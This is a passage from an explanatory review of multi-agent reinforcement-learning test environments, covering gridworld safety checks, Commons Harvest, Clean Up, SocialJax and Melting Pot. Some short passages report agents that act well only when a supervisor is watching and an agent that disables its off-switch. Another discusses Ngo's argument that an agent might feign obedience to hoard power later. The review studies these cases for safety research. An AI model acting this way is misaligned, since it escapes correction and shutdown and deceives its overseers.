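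The table gives their times for a billion steps of Coins on one machine. The last column uses these times to calculate how long 500 runs in a row would take. An experiment like the one on apple supply and removal time would need that many to test five values of each setting, with 20 repeats of every combination.

| Software | One run | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SocialJax | 3 hours | 2 months |
| Melting Pot 2.0 with the RLlib library | 150 hours | 8.6 years |
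| Melting Pot 2.0 with the Stable-Baselines3 library | 1,300 hours | 74 years |

Guo and colleagues put the speed-up at 50 times or more, though the range in their appendix is 30 to 800 times. They extrapolated the slower systems' times for a billion steps from measured speeds instead of running them that long. The tasks also differ. Agents in Melting Pot see images of up to 88 by 88 pixels, while those in SocialJax see an 11-by-11 grid of numbers, so some of the speed-up probably comes from simplifying what the agents see.

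Faster simulation weakens one argument for starting with simple environments. A group with a single graphics processor can now repeat experiments with seven players, so limited computing power alone no longer restricts it to two. But simple environments are still easier to control, and their results are easier to explain. Running a game five hundred times gives precise averages, but researchers who don't understand the game still won't know what caused them.

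Simple environments also save little when agents are built on large language models, because most of the cost comes from running the model, not the game. Pihlakas and Pyykkö ran 100 trials per environment for each of their reinforcement learners, but only one for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because of their budget.

### Tests arranged in stages

Leike and colleagues thought of their grids as "minimal safety checks", to be followed by more complex and realistic worlds. They left out problems involving several agents because these were harder to specify in a grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five of the grids with more realistic text versions of the same problems, set in tasks such as moving a database or reviewing compliance. The grid descriptions cover the layout and the possible moves but not safety.

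Pihlakas and Pyykkö go further by building the stages into their design. Their nine environments share one framework and a map with a usable area of five by five squares. They recommend starting with minimal complexity so that the test measures the intended behaviour, then enlarging the map or adding objects and agents. Training and testing use different random layouts, so an agent is less likely to pass just by memorising a route.

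The first stage covers single needs and dangers. An agent collects food, avoids harmful squares or wandering predators, keeps its food level from getting too low or too high, and harvests food that stops growing back if it eats everything. In the second stage, it has to balance food and drink, and then also collect gold and silver. The third stage has one environment, in which two agents share a food tile that only one can use at a time. An agent earns cooperation points whenever the other eats.

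The researchers compared the learners with an agent that moves at random and with one that follows handwritten rules. These are average scores per step in some of the environments:

| Stage and environment | Random | Best reinforcement learner | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| 1: Predators | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
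| 1: Food level within limits | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| 1: Food that can run out | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2: Food and drink within limits | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| 3: Food sharing | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

Early stages help show which feature of an environment causes an agent to fail. The best learners handled food and predators well but did no better than random movement once too much food became harmful. Starting with food, drink, gold and silver together would have shown only a very low score. Reference scores can also mislead, as they did when food could run out. The random agent scored highest because it was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread. The handwritten rules, which were meant to approximate the best possible score, gave too little weight to sustainability.

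An agent can do well in a later stage without passing the earlier ones, however. GPT-4o-mini failed two tests in the first stage and then did far better at sharing than any reinforcement learner, although a single trial is weak evidence. The sharing environment also removes the penalty for overeating, so an agent that failed earlier because it overate might do well here. The reinforcement learners' low scores are hard to interpret because the total combines cooperation with eating, hunger and movement. A greedy agent and an incompetent one could score similarly. The environment is also more a test of taking turns than a social dilemma like Gathering, since the score directly rewards letting the other agent eat.

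### What a small world may leave out

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their grids miss every problem caused by task complexity. Pihlakas and Pyykkö consider those grids arguably too simple even for their intended purpose, because they don't require agents to balance several objectives. Anderson sees a problem with testing agents one at a time, because the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group.

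A small test world may also be easy for an agent to recognise. In the "absent supervisor" grid, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when one is. Both algorithms tested learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. An agent that can tell a test from real use could similarly behave well only during the test.

In the essay *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo argues that agents trained together in rich worlds may develop their most intelligent behaviour without being directly rewarded for it. Agents competing for virtual food might invent ways to communicate or form coalitions because these help them get more food. Two agents with a single food tile have little use for a coalition, so a test that small would probably never reveal a tendency to form one.

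Ngo also worries that motives formed during long training will survive brief training on a new task. Suppose an agent has learned to amass resources and is then trained to run a company without hoarding. It might give up the old goal, or it might work out that obeying is the best way to gain power and hoard later. In either case, it would pass a simple test of obedience. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires unlearning something that training has rewarded for a very long time.

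In the same series of posts, *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo considers reversing the usual order of training. An agent would start in competition with other agents, then train alone in a large simulation, then on limited tasks such as games, and finally on answering questions. Ngo reasons that rich environments are dangerous but make it easier to get intelligence started, while an already capable agent could keep improving in safer ones. This works only if the agent loses the dangerous habits of its early training, and Ngo's own argument about lasting motives gives reason to doubt that it would. One suggested remedy is to remove, before the next phase, the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals. Ngo calls all the techniques in the series "speculative brainstorming", and no experiment supports this one.

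The proposal concerns the order of training and does not rule out testing in simple environments first. In practice, that order can still conflict with simple early tests, because many experiments, including those using Gathering, train and test agents in the same environment. If an agent's character depends on the environment it was trained in, an agent trained in a small grid is a poor substitute for one trained in a rich world, however carefully researchers test it.

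Leibo and colleagues answer the complaint that small games are unrealistic by arguing that researchers should prefer the simpler of two models of the same thing and add realism only when it changes the conclusion. Their own games met this standard, since the opposite effects of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack do not appear in a payoff table. But researchers usually have to add a feature to learn whether it matters. The principle therefore supports adding features one at a time, which faster simulation makes easier, more than it supports staying with the smallest world.

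### Whether a behaviour can arise, and how often

A simple test can show that a behaviour is possible and, if researchers vary the conditions, what causes it, but not how often it will occur elsewhere. A2C learned to disable its off-switch, although nobody rewarded it for doing so, because it lost more reward on average from freezing than from taking the detour. If the chance of freezing is q, the direct route earns 42(1 − q) − 100q on average, or 42 − 142q, while the detour past the button always earns 38. Pressing the button therefore earns more only when q is above 4/142, or about 3 percent. Leike and colleagues chose 50 percent; at 1 percent, a reward-maximising agent would leave the button alone. Running the same grid more times would not show how often agents in the outside world will face a chance above 3 percent.

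Good behaviour in a simple test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Leike and colleagues point out that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and they expect an algorithm that is unsafe in a simple world to be unsafe in a complicated one. That expectation is most convincing when the fault lies in the algorithm, as in the whisky example, and less so for GPT-4o-mini's trouble with predators. The model received object positions as a list and had to answer with one-word moves, so its low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

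Researchers often cannot carry the same agent from one test to the next. A policy trained in one Melting Pot game does not work in another if the observations or the available actions differ. Researchers then have to train new agents with the same algorithm and compare the algorithm's tendency to produce cooperative agents at each stage. With language-model agents, one model can read descriptions of many environments and act in all of them.

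## Groups that share a resource

In Gathering, two players compete for apples that always grow back. Fishing crews face a harder problem because many of them share one stock and can together wipe it out. DeepMind's games Commons Harvest and Clean Up test this situation, with several players sharing a resource that they can wipe out.

As a group grows, each player bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. Suppose that picking a certain apple now means the group gets 3 fewer apples later, with the loss shared evenly. An agent alone in the orchard would lose 3 apples to gain 1, so it should leave the apple. One of twelve agents would lose only a quarter of an apple to gain 1, so it should pick, although the group ends up 2 apples worse off. If all twelve act this way, they soon strip the orchard bare, an outcome economists call the tragedy of the commons.

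*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two types of group dilemma. In a commons dilemma, such as Commons Harvest, each player is tempted to take too much of something everyone shares. In a public goods dilemma, such as Clean Up, someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares.

### Commons Harvest

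The game now known as Commons Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents collect apples for 1,000 steps. The chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
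| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch slows its recovery, and taking the last apple destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps with one hit, with no direct effect on either agent's reward. Each agent learned independently, using the same kind of small deep Q-network as in Gathering.

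An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible strategy. The algorithm can therefore learn restraint when the agent that overpicks also bears the consequences.

### Four measures for a group

One agent's reward is a poor guide to how a group is doing, so the researchers defined four measures and averaged each over episodes. Here N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rⁱ the total reward of agent i.

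- **Total return**, also called efficiency, is the reward the whole group collects per step: U = (R¹ + … + Rᴺ) / T.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N Σᵢ Rⁱ).
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards: S = (t¹ + … + tᴺ) / N, where tⁱ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward.
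- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − B) / T, where B is the total number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a hit.

Suppose four agents collect 10 apples each. Equality is then 1. If one of them collects all 40, the sum of the differences is 240 and the denominator is 320, so equality is 1 − 240/320, or 0.25. The lowest value is 1/N, which makes equality scores hard to compare between groups of different sizes. A group that picks at a steady rate throughout a 1,000-step episode has a sustainability of about 500, while one that strips the orchard by step 500 scores about 250. If three of twelve agents are out of play at every step, peace is 9.

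### Learning to ruin the orchard, and recovering

In the first of three phases of group training, which lasted about 900 episodes, agents moved more or less at random and picked whatever apples they came across. They soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit, and peace rose. Apples stayed plentiful, and total return was close to its peak.

The agents then became good at finding apples, and between roughly episodes 900 and 1,500 they stripped the orchard. At the height of this phase, the apples were gone about 500 steps into an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random.

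After about episode 1,500, agents learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival with the beam leaves more for them. They later used the beam even when apples were less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while total return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

In this last phase, peace falls while return and sustainability rise, because agents remove their rivals and fewer are left to pick apples. Whether cooperation seems to be breaking down or improving depends on which measure a researcher follows. High sustainability is weak evidence of restraint, since it can also result from having fewer agents picking.

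Equality and sustainability can also move in opposite directions. In one experiment, the researchers gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The agent with the beam collected more apples than the others.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had beams, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, which made it easy to defend, rewards were much less equal than when regions had several entrances or there were no walls. The first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer.

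### Clean Up

In Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues placed five agents in a world with an orchard and a river. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level none grow at all, and each episode starts just past that level. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they have to leave the orchard to do so. An agent earns more by staying in the orchard while others clean, but no agent earns anything if nobody cleans.

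Agents can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from the agent that receives it. The researchers' own five-player version of Commons Harvest uses the same fines in place of the beam that removes players. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because a fined agent stays in the orchard and keeps picking.

Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary self-interested agents in both games, using an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and the agents did not reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Clean Up is especially hard to learn because an agent gets no immediate reward for cleaning. The apples appear later, in another part of the map, where any agent nearby can take them.

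### Payoffs for many players

The two-by-two payoff table of the earlier games does not extend well to larger groups. With five players and two moves, it would need a five-dimensional grid with 32 cells. If the players are interchangeable, a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is enough. It plots what a cooperator earns and what a defector earns as two curves against the number of other players who cooperate.

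Let C(i) be the payoff of a cooperator and D(i) that of a defector when i others cooperate. In a group of N players, the conditions Hughes and colleagues set for a social dilemma are:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0): all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
3. D(i) > C(i) when i is small (fear), or when i is large (greed), or both.

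With N = 2 these are the conditions from the two-player table, except that they leave out the rule against taking turns at exploitation.

For example, suppose each player who cooperates loses 2 points and adds 1 point to the score of each of the five players, including their own. If i other players cooperate, a cooperator earns i + 1 − 2 = i − 1 points, and a defector earns i.

| Other cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
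|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A player always gets 1 more by defecting, so both fear and greed are present, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 0 if none do. On a diagram, the curves would be parallel rising lines, with the defector's on top.

In games like Commons Harvest, researchers estimate the curves by simulation, as they do payoff tables. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* estimates them for agents that use the beam and agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, beam users earned more than non-users in every mix of the two, so each agent gains by using the beam whatever the others do. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Some fighting helped the group, but the agents' incentives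 led to more of it than was good for them.

The choice of cooperators and defectors matters here as it did in Gathering. Hughes and colleagues produced both by changing the environment. In Commons Harvest, they prevented cooperators from picking apples where they were sparse. In Clean Up, they stopped defectors from cleaning and gave cooperators a small share of the group's reward. With these agents, both games met the conditions.

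### What SocialJax adds

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for all nine games in SocialJax, the fast test suite from the previous section. They produced cooperators through prosocial training, which rewards each agent for the group's return, and defectors by training on individual reward. They then combined the two types in different proportions and averaged rewards over 30 episodes.

All three Commons Harvest maps showed fear without greed, meaning that an agent does best by holding back if all the others do, and by grabbing apples once some of them grab. On the open map, a single defector did severe harm by taking the last apple in each patch. On a map with two separate rooms, severe harm required more than one defector, since a lone defector that has emptied one room must find its way into the other.

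In Clean Up, the motive for defecting was greed instead. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and once enough of them did, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard. Selfish groups do badly in both games, but the problems differ. Trusting others to cooperate would be enough in Commons Harvest, as in the Stag Hunt, but in Clean Up it would make free-riding more attractive.

Some of a cooperator's losses among defectors may come from playing with unfamiliar partners, as may also be true in the payoff tables for Gathering. The next section discusses this problem.

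Guo and colleagues also tested reward exchange, the kind of sharing behind the self-interest measure in the section on Gathering. If each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

where n is the number of agents. They describe the strength of the exchange by a ratio, which is how much an agent values a point for one other agent compared with a point for itself. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it values every agent's points equally.

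In the worked example above, cooperating costs an agent 1 point overall and gives 1 point to each of four others. At a ratio of ρ, the agent values this at 4ρ − 1, so it gains by cooperating once ρ exceeds a quarter. The trained agents needed different amounts of exchange in different games. The table gives average returns for five of them:

| Game | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Shared reward |
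|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or mine more valuable gold together. In Gift Refinement, they can give away tokens, which gain value when given. Purely selfish agents did worst in every game. A quarter ratio was enough in Coop Mining, barely helped on the open Commons Harvest map, and let agents succeed in Clean Up, where they had failed completely.

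In Clean Up, fully shared reward produced only a little over half the return of a sharing ratio of 0.5, so more sharing was not always better. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent struggles to tell which of its own actions helped, and can do well while others do the work. Results at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 340 and 410), so the exact best ratio is uncertain.

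Selfish agents fail in Commons Harvest even though its payoffs give an agent no reason to defect when the others cooperate. The failure comes from how the agents learn, which a Schelling diagram, like a payoff table, doesn't show. Independent learners start out with no restraint. By the time one of them could learn the value of sparing a patch, the others are already stripping it, so grabbing apples is the better response.

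### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues also tried changing the agents' motives. They borrowed an economic model of inequity aversion, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt. In their version, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

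Here α is the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals of reward, e, in which older rewards count for less. If one agent's total is 6 and the other four agents each have 2, guilt lowers the first agent's reward by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points per step when β = 0.05, the value Hughes and colleagues found to work best.

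The two motives helped in different games:

| | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Clean Up, a guilty agent can reduce its discomfort by cleaning, because cleaning helps apples grow for others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high return without relying on fines. Envious agents fine those who earn more, but these fines do little to teach agents to clean.

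Commons Harvest requires agents to leave some apples unpicked. Guilt is an unreliable signal of when to do this because the pattern of apples changes quickly. Envious agents immediately fined those that picked too much, and the others learned to pick less. The fines took a large amount of the group's reward, so its total return improved much less than the number of apples it ate.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers delayed the penalties for guilt in Clean Up and for envy in Commons Harvest, and the benefits disappeared. This supports their view that guilt and envy work by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm comes much later.

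A test in only one of the two games would therefore have been misleading, as with network size in Gathering and Wolfpack. Selfish agents can also exploit guilty ones, so guilt works only if most of the group feels it. A test with identical agents would not show this weakness.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained agents to aim for a particular balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others. In Clean Up, agents that aimed for an equal balance earned a return of only 51, compared with 1,411 for agents that aimed to put others first. This may be because a group in which nobody has any apples is perfectly equal. On the open Commons Harvest map, agents that aimed to put others first sometimes left apples unpicked for others to take, and their return was only 255, compared with 420 for agents with shared reward.

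### People in the same game

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment with a revised interpretation, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

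Each group played seven episodes in which players had different colours and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. They also played seven anonymous episodes, in which the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own cleaning record. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first. Participants received half a penny per point on top of a fixed payment.

Ordinary learners would have been a poor match, since they hardly cooperate in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues therefore gave their agents a concern for reputation, in the form of an extra penalty:

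penalty = α × max(c̄ − c, 0) + β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, the penalty for falling below the average is about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount. The researchers trained 120 agents per condition, each for 100 million steps. In the anonymous condition, the agents had poorer information about what the others had cleaned.

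| Group average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Every effect had the same direction in agents as in people. When players could identify one another, groups cleaned more, earned more and took turns more, and they divided the river into separate territories less. The sizes of the effects differed more. Identifiability raised return by 25 percent for people and 78 percent for agents, and it raised turn-taking by 0.04 for people and 0.19 for agents.

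Anonymous groups of people still did 85 percent as much cleaning and earned 80 percent as much as identifiable groups. Hughes and colleagues' 2025 statement that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this setting is therefore too strong.

The match in cleaning is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers built in a motive that depends on seeing what others contribute. Turn-taking is a better test because nobody programmed it, but the penalty for falling below the average encourages agents to share the work, which may be enough to produce some rotation.

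The researchers suggest that agents discover turn-taking more easily than territories. A player in the orchard can see a cleaner return and notice that apples soon become scarcer, which is a useful cue to go and clean. But random exploration rarely keeps five agents in five separate parts of a river. However, people often divided the resource into territories in laboratory games closer to Commons Harvest, according to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

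The payoffs give a closer match. McKee and colleagues counted a person as a cooperator in an episode if they spent at least 76 steps cleaning. A lone cooperator collected 150 apples on average, more than the 110 collected by a member of a group of defectors, so fear of being the only cooperator was no reason to defect. Greed was a reason, because a defector among four cooperators averaged 466 apples, compared with 372 per person when all five cooperated. Hughes and colleagues had found the same pattern with learning agents in 2018, and Guo and colleagues also found it in SocialJax.

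However, people and agents played with different settings. The researchers adjusted the game for human reaction times and made people's episodes twice as long. Apples in the people's version grew at full speed until waste covered 30 percent of the river, while growth in the agents' version slowed as soon as any waste appeared. With 30 percent of the river polluted, an apple's chance of growing back was 6.7 percent per step for people and about 0.2 percent for agents. Differences in how much people and agents earned or cleaned may therefore come from the settings as much as from the players.

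The experiment also gives little evidence that people learn to cooperate the way the agents do. After a short tutorial, people's returns did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. The agents needed 100 million steps of trial and error to reach a similar pattern of behaviour.

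## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Most of the experiments so far scored agents playing with the partners they had trained with, which is called self-play. A high self-play score may mean that the agents have learned to cooperate, or only that they have adapted to one another.

In Pure Coordination, one of the games in Melting Pot, eight players collect resources of three colours. When two players meet, they earn most if they have collected the same colour, and no colour is better than another. In 2021 tests by Leibo and colleagues, agents that had trained together earned 4.4 points each per episode. When one of them joined seven strangers that all favoured a single colour, it earned 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 points, depending on the colour. It could have done much better, since agents trained directly with these strangers earned between 3.2 and 3.7.

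Agents trained through self-play often settle on arbitrary conventions and then fail with partners that follow different ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common weakness of self-play. In a social dilemma, unfamiliar partners may also be less cooperative than the agents' own group.

### The Melting Pot protocol

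Melting Pot separates the physical world from the players in it. The map, objects and rules form the substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and the strangers are the background population. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario, which researchers use only for testing. A test has four steps:

1. Train a group of agents on the substrate, by any method and for as long as you like, without access to the background population.
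2. Freeze the agents, so that they stop learning.
3. Fill some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with background agents.
4. Average the total reward of the focal agents over many episodes.

In symbols, let N be the number of players, and let cᵢ be 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a background agent. If m players are focal and Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in an episode, the score is

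focal return = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ]

Here E is the expected value over chance events in the game and the random choice of policies for each place. The score is the average reward per focal agent. If three focal agents earn 90, 60 and 30 points while four strangers earn 200 each, the score is 60. The strangers affect the score only by changing what the focal agents earn.

The policy for each focal place comes from a separate random draw, so the same policy can fill several places. This penalises groups with a fixed division of labour. Suppose that, of seven agents trained to play Clean Up, two always clean the river and five always eat apples. In a scenario with four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26 percent. The group would do better if each agent could clean or eat as needed.

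### Residents, visitors and copies

Leibo and colleagues explain the need for different tests with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they have to drive well in both cases.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers. This tests whether the group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In one Clean Up scenario, three bots that never clean join four focal agents. A group that relies on particular members to do all the cleaning will probably do badly.

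In visitor mode, unfamiliar background bots outnumber the focal agents, and scenarios often test whether a newcomer can recognise the bots' conventions and adapt to them. In another Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four bots that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. The visitors do best by doing whichever task the bots are not doing. In one version the bots eat first, so a visitor that permanently stops cooperating at the first sign of selfishness would misjudge them. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal and background agents.

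The universalization test draws one policy from the focal population and uses copies of it for every player, so no agent meets a stranger. It shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Policies that free ride or rigidly specialise in one job fail because necessary work goes undone. With the two cleaners and five eaters above, every player would be an eater 71 percent of the time. Because researchers could easily include this test in training, Leibo and colleagues treat it more as a way to diagnose failures than as a test of generalisation.

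### How to make a stranger

Programming dozens of strangers by hand would take a long time, so Leibo and colleagues trained most of the behaviour, in three stages.

The designer first specifies what a bot should do and chooses rewards that encourage it. These rewards can depend on events that earn focal agents no reward. In a team game of capture the flag, the bots earned 1 point for hitting an opponent, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. When a single reward could not produce the intended behaviour, the designers trained several simple behaviours and wrote a short program to switch between them. One such bot cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

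The bots then train, sometimes with extra agents that stand in for the future focal population. Without such practice, a bot might behave as intended only among other bots. Finally, the designers test each bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject any that do not behave as specified.

This method can produce partners for testing skills that no existing agent has. In one version of Commons Harvest, each orchard has two entrances. Two players must each guard one entrance and trust the other not to overpick. Leibo and colleagues did not know how to train agents to trust in this way, so they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. The bots learned to guard one entrance and pick on their own side, which makes them reliable partners although they have no general grasp of trust.

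### The 2021 experiment

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one that had done well in single-agent tasks; and OPRE, which is designed for games with several players. They trained each algorithm on individual reward and, except in purely competitive games, also trained a prosocial variant. Every agent trained for a billion steps. They did only one training run for each combination of algorithm and substrate, so small differences may be due to chance.

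Raw returns can be misleading. In a cooking game where one focal agent joined three competent cooks, A3C earned 212 points, but an agent that moved at random earned 199. The other three did nearly all the work. Leibo and colleagues therefore used the random agent as a rough lower bound. For a rough upper bound they trained "exploiters", which practised on the test scenario itself. They then rescaled the returns:

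score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

In one scenario, for example, the random agent earned 1.3, the exploiter 54.4 and prosocial V-MPO 3.7. V-MPO's score was therefore (3.7 − 1.3)/(54.4 − 1.3), or about 0.05.

### Prosocial agents among strangers

Agents trained on the group's reward ("prosocial") did well in self-play but often badly with partners they had not met. The table gives average returns in three games for these agents and for agents trained on their own reward ("selfish").

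| Game and partners | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: familiar partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt: seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt: seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: familiar partners | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: two defectors among eight players | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
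| Commons Harvest, open: familiar partners | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| Commons Harvest, open: two overpickers among sixteen players | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Commons Harvest, open: six overpickers among sixteen players | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 10.4 |

Leibo and colleagues use the Stag Hunt to illustrate the problem. In self-play, prosocial agents scored about as well as selfish ones or better, but they had learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation by defectors. The results with hare hunters fit this explanation, although "exploitation" is a little strong, because a hare hunter in this version earns 2 whatever its partner does and gains nothing extra when a stag hunter gets 0.

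The explanation does not cover the results with stag hunters, where cooperation was the right choice but prosocial agents still earned much less than selfish ones. Some prosocial agents may have left the hunting to others, a known drawback of shared reward, but Leibo and colleagues do not test whether this caused the result.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a clearer case of exploitation. Two defectors among eight players cut the prosocial agents' returns by about 70 percent, to slightly less than selfish agents earned. If all players met equally often, a cooperator would meet a defector in two of every seven encounters and lose only 29 percent. The loss may have been larger because the defectors started more than their share of encounters or disrupted those between cooperators.

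In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones or better when playing with two outsiders that overpicked and often fired their beams, but worse when playing with six. Selfish agents earned about 16 points in every case, because they strip the orchard even without overpicking outsiders.

### Clean Up and the division of labour

In Clean Up, only prosocial training produced clearly better results than chance across the scenarios as a whole. In self-play, selfish groups earned nothing, as in SocialJax, while prosocial groups earned 37 to 189 points per agent, depending on the algorithm.

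Results in individual scenarios were more mixed. Selfish OPRE agents earned 331 points each when they visited four bots that did almost nothing but clean, while prosocial OPRE agents earned 291. When three bots that never cleaned joined four focal agents, selfish groups again earned nothing. Prosocial V-MPO did best, but it earned only 28 points, compared with 189 in self-play. The exploiter also earned nothing, although it had trained on that scenario. It was a selfish learner, and the focal agents had to clean for one another, so its score was not a useful upper bound.

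The universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, showed how much some groups relied on specialists. In a chemistry game, players must carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. OPRE agents earned 238 points in self-play and between 139 and 178 with strangers, but only 1.5 in the universalization test. Prosocial V-MPO agents in Clean Up dropped from 189 points to 14. These agents had apparently each learned one job and relied on others to do the rest. In the chemistry game, the tests with strangers alone would not have shown this, because the focal agents usually had enough different partners to cover both cycles.

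### What happens to the strangers

The focal return measures how well the tested agents do for themselves, which isn't the same as how well they cooperate. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a focal agent meets seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and the designers consider exploitation the right response. Selfish A3C earned 31 points there and prosocial A3C earned 6.

Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured the average return of the background population and how evenly it was distributed, using the equality measure from Commons Harvest. They left out purely competitive games and scenarios in which focal agents were in the majority. On average, the background population earned more when it played with prosocial agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners.

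Prosocial agents usually did not make the strangers' returns less equal. In Chicken, however, they greatly raised the strangers' average return but made the returns slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger found a prosocial agent to take advantage of. An agent with a low score can thus still benefit others. If the strangers represent people who will share a road or a market with the agents, the strangers' return may matter more to a developer than the focal return.

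### Melting Pot 2.0

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite in *Melting Pot 2.0* to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. They added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities or views, and trained each algorithm three times per substrate instead of once.

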